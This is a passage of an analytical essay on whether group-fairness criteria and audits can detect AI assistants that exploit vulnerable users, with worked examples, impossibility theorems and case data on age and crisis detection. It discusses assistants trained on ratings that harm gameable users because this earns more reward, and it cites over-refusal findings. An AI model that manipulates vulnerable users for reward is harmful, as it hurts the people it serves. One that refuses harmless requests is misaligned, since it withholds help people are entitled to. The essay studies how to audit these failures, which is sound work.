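To apply parity to an assistant, one can replace the loan with a harmful reply, *H*:

P(*H* = 1 | *G* = a) = P(*H* = 1 | *G* = b)

Demographic parity means that the harm rate is the same for every group. But the formula doesn't define harm, and auditors who define it differently can reach opposite verdicts on the same assistant. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) describes two users who ask for the same career advice. The assistant gives both similar factual recommendations, so an audit of refusals finds no gap, even if the quality of the interaction differs. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that models' needless requests for clarification were concentrated in conversations where users stated their identity. It counts these requests as denials of service because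 the user still hasn't got what they asked for. An auditor who counted them as ordinary replies would miss that difference.

Most existing measures also leave out the reply's effect on the user. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 791 measures from research on AI ethics. Of the 367 concerned with fairness, 87.5% assess the model or its output. Such measures are a poor fit for an assistant that gives everyone the same cheerful tips on fasting, because the harm depends on who reads the tips.

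Equalized odds and calibration also require a true answer to compare the model's output with, and sometimes there isn't one. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six models to invent a US chief executive, 30 times each. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. An invented person has no real sex to compare with the model's choice, so neither criterion can be applied. Advice to a real user does have a good or bad outcome, but the assistant's developer rarely finds out what it was.

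An auditor can use some other fact as the true state, but the choice affects the result. Suppose teenagers get harmful replies more often than adults only because they ask more often about extreme diets. If the auditor compares teenagers and adults who asked about the same topic, the gap disappears. One could argue that this result is correct because the assistant treats the same question the same way, or that the developer should have made the answers about diets safer, knowing who asks for them. Zheng and colleagues note that choosing which factors to hold constant is already a moral decision, which can't be settled with the data.

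Even after all these choices are made, the criteria don't explain why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues call a criterion "oblivious" if it depends only on the statistics of groups, predictions and true states. They construct two situations in which these statistics are identical. In one, the best predictor of repayment uses something that merely indicates an applicant's group, such as the language spoken at home. In the other, it uses wealth, which directly affects repayment and is correlated with group. Only the first looks like profiling, but no oblivious criterion can distinguish the two. Similarly, if an assistant gave more harmful replies to non-native speakers, we couldn't tell from the harm rates alone whether it understood them less well or had learned that they were easier to mislead.

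### Refusals

Equalized odds works best for an assistant's refusals, because a refusal is close to a yes-or-no decision and people can often judge from the request itself whether the assistant should have refused. The two possible errors are refusing a harmless request and answering a harmful one.

*Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021) illustrates a similar problem with a made-up insurer that checks claims for fraud. A third of the claims are fraudulent among both men and women. The insurer's system flags 31% of men's claims and 38% of women's, a modest difference. But among legitimate claims, it flags 21% of men's and 43% of women's, so honest women are about twice as likely as honest men to face an unnecessary check.

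Here is how the same comparison might look for an assistant that gets 1,000 requests from each of three groups:

| Group | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 13.5% |
| B | 270 of 300 | 35 of 700 | 30.5% |
| C | 55 of 100 | 80 of 900 | 13.5% |

The assistant satisfies equalized odds for groups A and B because it refuses 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones from each. Its overall refusal rates for the two groups differ only because group B sends more harmful requests. The assistant satisfies demographic parity for groups A and C, but it treats group C worse, answering more of its harmful requests and refusing more of its harmless ones.

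*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) warns that this problem affects real benchmarks, because some demographic groups appear more often in toxic prompts and others in harmless ones. The audit therefore looks at both errors. It found uneven compliance with toxic prompts, as well as refusals of harmless statements that merely mention a group. One model responded to "Judaism is my heritage and my identity" by refusing to say anything discriminatory.

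Other studies measure one error at a time. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used harmful prompts aimed at different groups. Models often refused more when the target was a historically marginalised group, such as transgender people, and complied most often when the target was men or women in general. By nationality, refusal rates were consistently among the highest for prompts targeting Mexicans and among the lowest for those targeting Americans, Canadians and French people. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured false refusals when the prompt included a persona, such as a Black person. The average false refusal rate across models was 14.68%. For the Black persona, it was 47.85% among Llama models and 9.37% among Gemma 2 models.

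The groups in these three studies are the people a prompt mentions, the people it attacks or the personas it contains, not the assistant's users. An assistant that refuses to write jokes about transgender people may still give transgender users worse medical advice.

Whether a request is harmful can also depend on the user. A question about the maximum dose of a painkiller is harmless from most people but alarming from someone who has just described wanting to die. If annotators label requests without seeing the rest of the conversation, they'll mark that person's question as harmless, and the assistant's caution will count as an error under equalized odds.

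### General-purpose models and bounded tasks

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that group fairness criteria do not carry over to general-purpose language models. A tool that predicts reoffending usually serves one jurisdiction, so its developers can test it on that jurisdiction's mix of people, but a general-purpose model has no identifiable target population. The paper cites a result by Lechner and colleagues that no non-trivial model can be fair across every population it might be applied to.

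Tasks also differ in which traits should matter. A lender should ignore an applicant's sex, but a doctor may need to know it, and so may an assistant helping with an email about a dispute between a man and a woman. Removing information about sex to make the model fair for lending could therefore make it worse at the other two tasks. Testing every combination of population, task and trait soon becomes impossible as their numbers grow.

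An overall harm rate can mislead when groups use the assistant for different tasks. Suppose 5% of health conversations and 1% of homework conversations are harmful, whoever the user is. If health makes up 20% of group A's conversations and 60% of group B's, and the rest are about homework, the overall harm rates are 1.8% and 3.4%. The assistant violates parity overall but satisfies it within each task. If group B's mix of tasks changes, the gap will change too, even if the model stays the same.

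The main reply is that an auditor can test one bounded task at a time. Anthis and colleagues accept this and recommend evaluations designed for particular contexts. They also acknowledge that they did not derive their claims mathematically, and that it remains open how far real systems could partly satisfy the criteria. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025) applies demographic parity to one such task, testing whether models systematically favour some library users over others because of their demographic group. It allows appropriate differences, such as a more formal tone for people in some institutional roles.

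I think this reply rebuts the claim that group criteria are useless for language models, but it helps less with exploitation. A library has a standard for the service every visitor should get, so a worse answer is fairly easy to recognise. There is no such standard for a companion chatbot talking to a lonely user, because the right answer depends heavily on the person.

### An assistant that passes

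Even for one bounded task with an agreed definition of harm, a demographic comparison can miss exploitation completely. Suppose an assistant harms 90% of vulnerable users and 1% of other users. It ignores demographic group, 4% of each group is vulnerable, and every user has one conversation:

| Group | Harmful conversations, vulnerable users | Harmful conversations, other users | Overall harm rate |
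|---|---|---|---|
| A | 360 of 400 | 96 of 9,600 | 4.56% |
| B | 180 of 200 | 48 of 4,800 | 4.56% |

In both groups, 4% of users are vulnerable, and the assistant harms 90% of them and 1% of other users. The overall harm rate is 0.04 × 90% + 0.96 × 1% = 4.56% in each group, so demographic parity holds even though 79% of the users harmed are vulnerable.

Equalized odds holds too, if the true state is whether a user is vulnerable, *V*:

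P(*H* = 1 | *V* = *v*, *G* = a) = P(*H* = 1 | *V* = *v*, *G* = b), for *v* = 0 and *v* = 1

In both groups, the harm rate is 90% among vulnerable users and 1% among other users. The formula includes vulnerability, but it only compares vulnerable users in group A with those in group B.

Hardt and colleagues consider it an advantage of equalized odds that a perfect predictor always satisfies it. A bank that lends to exactly the people who would repay therefore meets the criterion. An exploitative assistant that harms every vulnerable user and nobody else also meets it, because this is the equivalent of perfect prediction.

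Adding more criteria wouldn't help. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite list of criteria can certify fairness, because two groups can pass every test on the list and still differ in some way that another test would reveal. The problem with the assistant in the example is even harder to detect because, as Smola and Smola point out, if the data for two groups have identical distributions, an algorithm that doesn't use the group satisfies every criterion, whatever else it does. If groups A and B contain the same mix of people, no test can find a difference between them.

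Dwork and colleagues anticipated this problem, which they call subset targeting. In one of their examples, a rule requires an advertiser to reach HIV-positive people at the same rate as the general population. An advertiser that mainly wants to reach people with AIDS can comply by showing the advertisement to many of them and to few other HIV-positive people.

Their own proposal compares individuals. Someone, perhaps a regulator, rates how different any two people are for the purposes of a task, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability of each outcome may then differ between them by no more than that number. In the example, a vulnerable user's chance of harm exceeds another user's by 0.89, so the assistant would violate the criterion unless the regulator had rated the two users almost completely different, at 0.89 or more.

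Dwork and colleagues describe choosing the distance as one of the most challenging parts of their framework. A distance of zero between a user in crisis and one who is merely curious would be wrong, because they need different replies. But a distance large enough to permit those replies may also permit some harmful ones.

### How calibration can help an exploiter

Calibration can protect users when the assistant tells them a probability. Suppose an assistant tells all users that a symptom has a 10% chance of being serious, but the true chance is 10% for men and 20% for women. Some women will then stay at home when they should see a doctor. Checking calibration separately for men and women would reveal the error.

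For exploitation, the relevant score is the probability that a harmful reply will work on the user, who never sees this score. The assistant doesn't have to calculate it explicitly, since training can produce behaviour that depends on it. In the earlier example of an assistant trained on ratings, a harmful reply had a higher expected reward than an honest one only if the probability that the user was gameable was above 55%.

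Suppose the assistant serves two groups of 1,000 users, each with 20 gameable members. The vulnerability cue is asking for reassurance. In both groups, 18 of the 20 gameable users ask for it, but far more of the other users do so in group B than in group A, because it is a common form of politeness in group B.

| Group | Users who show the cue | Gameable users among them | Share gameable |
|---|---|---|---|
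| A | 28 | 18 | 64% |
| B | 67 | 18 | 27% |
| Both together | 95 | 36 | 38% |

If the assistant gives all 95 users the same score of 38%, it violates calibration within groups, because the score is too low for group A and too high for group B. But 38% is below 55%, so the assistant earns more by being honest with everyone. Calibrating the scores within groups raises group A's score above 55%, so the assistant then earns more by harming the 28 users in that group.

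Calibration can also reduce the number of victims. If a harmful reply increased reward at scores above 30% instead of 55%, the assistant with the single score would harm all 95 users. Calibration would spare the 67 in group B, but only because harming them wouldn't increase reward. Better information about who is gameable can't reduce the highest reward an assistant can get by choosing whom to harm, and often increases that reward.

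Hardt and colleagues make a similar point about scores in general. If a score means the same thing in every group, it already includes any information a person's group gives about the outcome. They see this as a sign that the score makes full use of group membership for prediction, not as protection against discrimination.

Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a score is accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that scores applicants only by postcode, ignoring their income and credit history. If black and white applicants from the same postcode default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated. But if black applicants mostly live in postcodes with high default rates, the bank can use these scores to refuse nearly all of them, including many who would repay. Calibration is still worth requiring for a filter that finds vulnerable users in order to help them, where a more accurate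 score means more help for the right people.

### Comparing vulnerable users with everyone else

The obvious repair is to treat vulnerability itself as the group:

P(*H* = 1 | *V* = 1) = P(*H* = 1 | *V* = 0)

In the example, the harm rates are 90% and 1%, a gap of 89 percentage points. This comparison reveals the exploitation, but it requires much more information than a comparison by sex or age.

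Above all, the auditor has to know who is vulnerable. Researchers who simulate users know this because they wrote the users' descriptions. With real people, an auditor would need questionnaires, records or a classifier run on their conversations, all of which produce errors. The evidence also has to be independent of the harm, because the comparison becomes circular if the auditor calls users vulnerable because the assistant misled them.

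Labelling errors usually shrink the measured gap. Suppose the auditor's classifier is as accurate as the crisis filter described earlier, which missed 20% of the people it was meant to detect and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. Of 10,000 users, it would flag 320 of the 400 who are vulnerable and 960 of the 9,600 who aren't. The harm rate would be about 23% among flagged users and 1.8% among the rest, so the measured gap would fall from 89 points to 21, which is still easy to see. But if the assistant harmed only 10% of vulnerable users, the gap would fall from 9 points to about 2, which a small study could easily miss.

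These figures assume that the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's behaviour. If the assistant relies on a cue that the classifier doesn't detect, such as the favourite colour in the feedback-training experiments, the measured gap could be smaller still.

The auditor also has to group users by the weakness the assistant exploits. If an assistant exploits only lonely users, and they make up a tenth of the people the auditor classes as vulnerable, the harm rate for the whole vulnerable group will be about 10%, instead of the 90% among lonely users. A broad category such as "vulnerable adults" can therefore hide exploitation for the same reason that a demographic group can.

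Vulnerable users may also ask riskier questions, which would produce a gap even if the assistant treated everybody alike. To allow for this, an auditor could compare users who made the same kind of request, *Q*:

P(*H* = 1 | *V* = 1, *Q* = *q*) = P(*H* = 1 | *V* = 0, *Q* = *q*), for every kind of request *q*

This is another use of equalized odds, with vulnerability as the group and the kind of request as the true state. The auditor should classify the request before the assistant can influence the user. Otherwise, an assistant that steers lonely people towards risky subjects would seem to be only answering risky questions. The measure of harm can't rely on users' ratings, because gameable users give high ratings to harmful replies.

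Collecting this information is risky because an operator could use a list of users' weaknesses to exploit them. There is a good case for having an independent auditor hold the list and keep it out of the assistant's training data and user profiles.

Finally, equal harm rates are the wrong target. An assistant that harmed 90% of users in every group would satisfy the formula, an extreme case of levelling down, but one that harmed vulnerable users less often because it took extra care with them would not. A better rule would be one-sided, requiring that the harm rate for vulnerable users not exceed the rate for other users and that neither rate exceed a fixed limit.

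## The impossibility theorems and what they rule out

In 2016 and 2017, researchers proved that no realistic prediction system can satisfy all the fairness criteria at once when base rates differ between groups. The proofs apply to an assistant that guesses which users are children or in distress. The proofs are no excuse for an assistant that exploits vulnerable users, because it could avoid exploiting people without identifying who is vulnerable.

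### The COMPAS dispute

The theorems grew out of an argument about the court risk tool COMPAS. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores from Broward County with defendants' arrest records over the next two years. It treated medium and high scores as predictions that a defendant would reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reported that the tool made different mistakes about black and white defendants:

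| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who reoffended (hit rate) | 72% | 52% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who didn't (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk (precision) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica objected to the false positive rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the important comparison was precision. The share of defendants rated higher-risk who did reoffend was roughly equal for both races.

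Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a processing error had raised the overall rate of reoffending in ProPublica's data from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also affected the precision figures, but it hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main complaint still held. It was still unclear whether a better tool could have satisfied both sides.

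### Calibration against equal average scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that scores generally can't satisfy three fairness conditions at once. The first is calibration within groups. The other two require that people who have the predicted property get the same average score in every group, and that the same be true of people who don't have it. These two conditions extend equalized odds from yes-or-no decisions to scores. All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the system predicts perfectly.

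To prove this, suppose a system gives each user a score for the probability that they are vulnerable. If the scores are calibrated, 30 of every 100 users with a score of 30% are vulnerable, and the scores of those 100 users also add up to 30. The same is true at every other score, so a group's scores add up to the number of vulnerable users in it. The group's average score therefore equals its base rate, *p*.

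Let *x* be the average score of the vulnerable users and *y* the average score of the others. Then:

*px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*

Rearranging gives:

*y* = (1 − *x*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

The other two conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. But *p*/(1 − *p*) is larger in the group with the higher base rate, so *y* can be the same only if *x* = 1, which makes *y* = 0. Since no score can be above 1 or below 0, every vulnerable user must have a score of 1 and every other user a score of 0, which is perfect prediction.

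For example, suppose the base rates of vulnerability are 2% in group A and 10% in group B, and vulnerable users have an average score of 60% in both groups. Calibration then requires the other users to average 0.8% in group A and 4.4% in group B. Users who aren't vulnerable therefore score more than five times as high on average in group B as in group A.

If the base rates are equal, the system can satisfy all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as their score, although these scores don't distinguish between people. More informative scores may also satisfy the conditions, but Kleinberg and colleagues show that the most accurate scores sometimes don't. Satisfying all three can therefore reduce accuracy even when base rates are equal.

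The theorem doesn't depend on how anyone produces the scores. The same conflict would arise with a larger model, a different training method or a panel of psychologists, unless the scores contained no mistakes. Telling the system which group each person belongs to doesn't remove the conflict either.

Kleinberg and colleagues also considered conditions that hold only approximately. Suppose each may be off by a proportion *ε*. Then either the base rates differ by no more than *f*(*ε*), or people with the property have an average score of at least 1 − *f*(*ε*) in both groups, where:

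*f*(*ε*) = √*ε* × max(1, 3√*ε* + 3/4)

For a tolerance of 1%, *f* is 0.105. Base rates of 2% and 10% differ by only 0.08, so this general bound rules out nothing in the example, but the bound is loose. If we solve the equations for these two base rates and allow each condition to be off by 1%, vulnerable users' average score must still be at least 97%, and no one can predict vulnerability that well from a chat.

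### Precision against error rates

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a similar result for yes-or-no predictions, using precision instead of calibration. If *p* is the base rate, *v* the precision and *h* the hit rate, then:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *h*

To see why, suppose a detector of vulnerable users has a precision of 50% and a hit rate of 80% in two groups of 10,000 users each. Group A has 200 vulnerable users, and the detector flags 160 of them. Since half of its flags are wrong, it also flags 160 of the 9,800 users who aren't vulnerable, a false positive rate of 1.6%. Group B has 1,000 vulnerable users, and the detector flags 800 of them. It therefore also flags 800 of the other 9,000, a false positive rate of 8.9%.

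The designer can choose which of the three rates differs between the groups, but one of them has to:

| Rates kept equal | Rate that differs | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and hit rate | False positive rate | 1.6% | 8.9% |
| Hit rate and false positive rate | Precision | 50% | 84% |
| Precision and false positive rate | Hit rate | 80% | 15% |

The last choice would be terrible for group B, because the detector would miss 85% of its vulnerable users.

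The one exception is a detector that never raises a false alarm. Its precision is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups, even if it misses 20% of vulnerable users in each. This is easier to achieve than perfect prediction, but a vulnerability detector could probably do it only by flagging very few people.

The formula also shows how much of the COMPAS gap was unavoidable. If the tool's precision and hit rate had been the same for both races, and equal to its averages over all defendants, its false positive rates would have been about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. This gap of 16 percentage points follows from the base rates, but the real gap was 21 points, so the theorem doesn't show that all of it was unavoidable. The theorem also takes the base rates as given, although here they were rates of arrest, which depend on the police as well as on defendants.

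### Demographic parity against equalized odds

Equalized odds also conflicts with demographic parity. If a detector flags a share *h* of vulnerable users and a share *f* of other users, it flags this share of the whole group:

*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Equalized odds requires the hit rate *h* and the false positive rate *f* to be the same in both groups. The gap between the shares of groups A and B that the detector flags is then (*h* − *f*) times the difference in their base rates. For example, if *h* is 80%, *f* is 5%, and the base rates are 2% in group A and 10% in group B, the detector flags 6.5% of group A and 12.5% of group B.

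Demographic parity requires this difference to be zero. If the base rates differ, *h* must equal *f*, so the detector flags vulnerable users at the same rate as everyone else and is useless for identifying them.

The same formula is much more encouraging if *h* and *f* stand for harmful replies instead of flags. An assistant that harms vulnerable users no more often than other users can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds, whatever the base rates. The best case is a harm rate of zero in every group.

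The theorems depend on uncertainty. A court can't know who will reoffend, so any tool it uses will make mistakes that harm someone. No similar constraint forces an assistant to exploit people. A companion chatbot that pleads with lonely users to stay could stop pleading with all users, without having to identify the lonely ones.

### When the right reply depends on the user

This argument is incomplete if protecting people requires guessing who needs protection. For example, the right reply to a question about the maximum dose of a painkiller depends on whether the user is thinking of suicide. An assistant could avoid guessing by telling everyone the dose or telling nobody, but the first policy neglects people in crisis and the second fails everyone else. If the assistant guesses, its errors must fall unequally on groups with different base rates of suicidal thinking.

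The disagreement is partly about what counts as harm. If harm means only exploitation, an assistant can have a harm rate of zero without predicting anything about its users. If harm also includes neglecting people in crisis and withholding information from people who aren't, and no single reply is safe and useful for everyone, the assistant can reach zero only by guessing correctly every time who is in crisis. Perfect prediction of this kind is one of the exceptions in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem. How much this matters in practice depends on how many protections rely on guesses and how accurate those guesses are.

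### Guessing users' ages

OpenAI estimates the ages of ChatGPT users on a very large scale, using a system it announced in *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026). According to the help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system may consider the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. If it estimates that a user is under 18, ChatGPT switches to a version for teenagers, which *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes as having stronger protections around self-harm, eating disorders and sexual content. Adults switched by mistake can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document.

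The help page says age prediction is "not perfect" but gives no error rates. The best available figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarises. At times, the system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, this would leave about 12 million of them without the teenage protections.

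There is no public figure for how often ChatGPT's age-detection system mistakes adults for minors, although TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that it happens. OpenAI claims over a billion weekly users. If 900 million are adults and the system wrongly flags 5% of them, it would put 45 million adults in teen mode, along with 88 million minors. Its precision, the share of flagged users who are minors, would be 66%. To keep the same precision and hit rate in a country where 5% of users are minors and one where 20% are, the system would have to flag 2.4% of adults in the first and 11% in the second.

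OpenAI can't avoid this trade-off, but it can choose which error to make when the evidence is weak. It told Fortune (2025) that it would default to the under-18 version if it couldn't confidently confirm a user's age. That default burdens adults who reveal little about themselves. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the opposite choice in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*. Their detector reads only the conversation and doesn't classify the user as a minor if the evidence is insufficient, which leaves children who reveal little unprotected.

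False alarms are also likely to affect some kinds of adults more than others. Zhang and colleagues warn that a detector may mistake an adult for a minor because the conversation mentions school or family, so they require it to check whether each clue concerns the user or someone else. For example, it should not classify a mother as a minor because she asks about her son's exam. They tested the detector on 833 minors and 832 adults, including some adults chosen because they were easy to confuse with teenagers.

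Such a balanced test is useful for comparing detectors, but it can overstate their precision. A detector with a hit rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% has a precision of 90% if half of the users are minors, 50% if a tenth are, and 16% if 2% are.

Age is even harder to guess from a voice. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) gave audio language models recordings of children under 13. Depending on the model, between 2.5% and 42.5% of the responses put the child over 13, and every model that answered put some children aged 5 to 11 over 18. The models sometimes placed the same recording both under 13 and over 18. During the study, the provider of one model replaced it with a successor that refused nearly every question about age. An operator's published error rate could therefore go out of date even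 if its users stayed the same.

Some failures have nothing to do with uncertainty, and no theorem prevents a system from acting on what a user has just told it. For the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, registered accounts as adults and used them over many days in 2026. OpenAI had announced that stating an age between 13 and 17 was enough to switch an account to the teenage version. None of the accounts switched, even when the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

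### Detecting a crisis

Developers of crisis detectors have published more error rates. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, which employs four of the six researchers. Clinicians read a random sample of 600 and found six that involved suicide or self-harm, a base rate of 1%. An LLM judge had flagged all six, along with five of the other 594. Its hit rate was 100% and its false positive rate 0.8%, but its precision was only 55%.

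If the judge had the same hit rate and precision in a group with a base rate of 5%, its false positive rate would be 4.4%. Stamatis and colleagues did not compare groups of users, so nobody knows whether the judge's errors differ in this way. Six cases are also too few to establish the hit rate, for which the study's 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%.

Low precision doesn't mean the judge is bad. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* tested a filter that did slightly better on false positives.

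In the 2025 paper, the filter had a hit rate of 99.0% and a false positive rate of 0.8% on test messages, roughly half of which were crises. If only 1% of messages were crises, about 44% of the filter's alarms would be false even at these rates.

The same paper shows how differently two filters can balance their errors. A general-purpose filter from OpenAI raised one false alarm but missed 523 crisis messages, while one from NVIDIA raised 220 false alarms and missed 217.

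Ash also has a separate safety classifier, which missed 80 of the conversations that clinicians confirmed as involving suicide or self-harm. In 77 of these, the chatbot itself gave the user a crisis line or similar help. The other three involved self-harm without suicide risk. Most missed flags therefore did little damage, because the chatbot's ordinary reply was fairly safe. This weakens the objection that protection depends on a detector, although the chatbot still had to recognise distress from what the user wrote.

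However, an assistant that avoids dangerous answers by being cautious with everyone can also withhold harmless ones. Stamatis and colleagues gave Ash and several general-purpose models 30 questions about suicide, which clinicians had graded by risk. Ash never directly answered the five high-risk questions, whereas three GPT-5 models did so at average rates ranging from 34% to 79%. But Ash also directly answered the very-low-risk questions only 5% of the time, while the GPT-5 models always did.

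### Choosing which errors to equalise

Since some inequality is unavoidable, designers have to decide which kind does the least damage. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) distinguish a decision from its effect. A medical treatment may help a patient who has the disease and harm one who doesn't, so equal rates of treatment don't guarantee equal benefit.

Chouldechova makes a similar calculation for sentencing. If a higher-risk rating adds a fixed penalty, two groups' average penalties differ by that amount multiplied by the difference in how often they get the rating. At ProPublica's error rates, giving every higher-risk defendant an extra year in prison would add an average of 5.4 months for black defendants who wouldn't reoffend and 2.8 months for white defendants who wouldn't.

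By the same calculation, unequal errors should do less harm to an assistant's users if each false alarm has milder consequences. In the earlier example, the detector wrongly flagged 8.9% of users in group B and 1.6% in group A. If a false alarm only adds a crisis line to the reply, the difference hardly matters. If it locks users out until they upload a passport, about seven more people in every hundred have to do so in group B than in group A. Operators can make false alarms less harmful even when they can't make them equally common in both groups. When false alarms do little harm, it makes sense to keep hit rates equal and high, and to accept unequal false positive rates.

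Wilms and Heitz found that the best compromises between a decision-maker's goals and group fairness use a different cut-off score for each group, so two users with the same predicted risk could be treated differently because of their group. For some measures of fairness, the best rule selects people with lower probabilities ahead of those with higher ones. A crisis detector that worked this way would help people who were probably fine and pass over those most likely to be in danger, so a designer should reject such a rule even if it equalises the chosen measure.

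Different base rates don't force hit rates to differ, so unequal hit rates deserve particular suspicion. When the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, no parent got an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics, although a teenager who writes about suicide on the first day is in no less danger than one who has written about it for a month.

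Language could produce a similar gap. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, a child-safety expert says understanding how children talk about distress requires cultural interpretation. One Ash user referred to self-harm in a private code of shapes and colours that the safety classifier didn't recognise. A detector trained mostly on American teenagers might miss more crises elsewhere, though better training data could narrow the gap.

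To find such gaps, an operator has to measure hit rates separately for each group, which takes many confirmed cases. At a base rate of 1%, clinicians would have to read about 10,000 randomly chosen conversations from a group to find 100 crises. If the detector had caught 80 of them, the measured hit rate would still have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

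## Exploited users hidden inside demographic groups

An audit by race, sex or age can reveal exploitation only if exploitable users are more common in some of those groups than in others, and even then it understates the problem. Gambling debts, a recent bereavement, dependence on a chatbot or a habit of believing whatever sounds confident can make people of any race, sex or age easy to exploit. Many of these vulnerabilities are also temporary, unlike the labels in a demographic audit.

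### Vulnerability as a class and as a situation

Committees that approve medical research have argued for decades over which participants need extra protection. The traditional answer is a list of vulnerable groups, such as asylum seekers and people with disabilities. According to *Vulnerable data subjects* (Malgieri and Niklas, 2020), critics say these lists stigmatise the people on them, so some theorists, including the legal scholar Martha Fineman, treat vulnerability as a condition that all human beings share. The paper also describes the objection that this view ignores the injustices particular groups suffer. *Familiar ethical issues amplified*, which discusses research in disaster areas, adds that the concept becomes less useful when it applies to everyone.

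The bioethicist Florencia Luna proposes thinking of vulnerability as layers that a person can gain or lose one at a time. *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* recounts one of her examples. A woman becomes vulnerable if she lives in a country that limits women's reproductive rights, and more so if she is also poor and illiterate, but being a woman doesn't by itself make her vulnerable. In *Identifying and evaluating layers of vulnerability*, Luna (2019) adds that a layer is a disposition, so it's important to identify the conditions that activate it. She also describes "cascade" vulnerabilities, in which one layer sets off others. For example, a user who has given up gambling might be in little danger until payday. If he then gambles away his rent money, he may also lose his home and the friends he borrowed from, and come to rely on a chatbot for company.

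Sometimes the help itself makes a person vulnerable. The philosopher Catriona Mackenzie and her colleagues call this "pathogenic" vulnerability, according to *Supporting the development of critical data literacies in higher education*. An example would be a user who consults an assistant about every decision after a divorce and a year later can't decide anything without it. Demographic data collected before her first conversation could not have identified her as vulnerable in this way.

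Lists of groups are hard to avoid in practice. For *Exploring layers of vulnerability during COVID-19*, researchers in Indonesia, Nepal and Vietnam asked local informants to map vulnerabilities, and often got a list of groups instead. The researchers warn that they may have missed people by working from such lists.

Malgieri and Niklas apply Luna's theory to the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The GDPR mentions vulnerable people but names only children. Official guidance adds employees, patients, the elderly and others, as well as anyone with far less power than the organisation that holds their data. Malgieri and Niklas conclude that everyone is potentially vulnerable, but to different degrees and in different contexts.

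They also separate people who find it hard to understand or refuse what an organisation does with their data from people who are more likely to be hurt by the result. Users of an assistant differ in much the same way. A credulous retiree with large savings may be easy to influence but able to absorb a loss. An auditor who measured only credulity would miss a sceptical single parent with no savings, who could be ruined by one mistake.

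If vulnerability is a situation, it also matters when the auditor measures it. Suppose 2% of users are in a crisis in any given month, each crisis lasts a month, and nobody has two in a year. About 24% of users will have a crisis during the year, but a survey in January will find only the 2% who are in one that month. If the auditor still used the January labels in June, every user then in crisis would be in the comparison group. Labelling conversations instead of people avoids this mistake. It also lets the auditor compare the same person's conversations during and outside a crisis, which keeps race and sex constant.

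### Unequal shares of vulnerable users

The hypothetical assistant described earlier harms 90% of vulnerable users and 1% of others. When 4% of each demographic group was vulnerable, the groups had identical harm rates. Suppose instead that 6% of group A and 2% of group B are vulnerable, and each group has 10,000 users:

| Group | Vulnerable users harmed | Other users harmed | Overall harm rate |
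|---|---|---|---|
| A | 540 of 600 | 94 of 9,400 | 6.34% |
| B | 180 of 200 | 98 of 9,800 | 2.78% |

The demographic comparison now shows a gap of about 3.6 percentage points, but the gap between vulnerable and other users is still 89 points. If *a* and *b* are the shares of vulnerable users in the two groups, the relation between the gaps is:

demographic gap = (*a* − *b*) × (harm rate of vulnerable users − harm rate of others)

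In this case, the demographic comparison shows a gap of 0.04 × 0.89 = 0.0356, which is 1/25 of the real gap. It would show the full gap only if everyone in one group were vulnerable and nobody in the other group was.

The overall rates also aren't enough to identify the cause of the gap. An assistant that harmed 6.34% of group A and 2.78% of group B at random, regardless of vulnerability, would produce the same rates.

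An operator could close the demographic gap just by cutting the harm rate for group A's vulnerable users from 90% to about 31%. Both groups would then have an overall harm rate of 2.78%, but the assistant would still harm 90% of the vulnerable users in group B. Giving extra protection only to group A would cover 9,400 people who aren't vulnerable and miss 200 of the 800 who are.

### How many users an audit needs

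Small gaps are expensive to detect. If the harm rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual approximation for the number of users needed in each group is:

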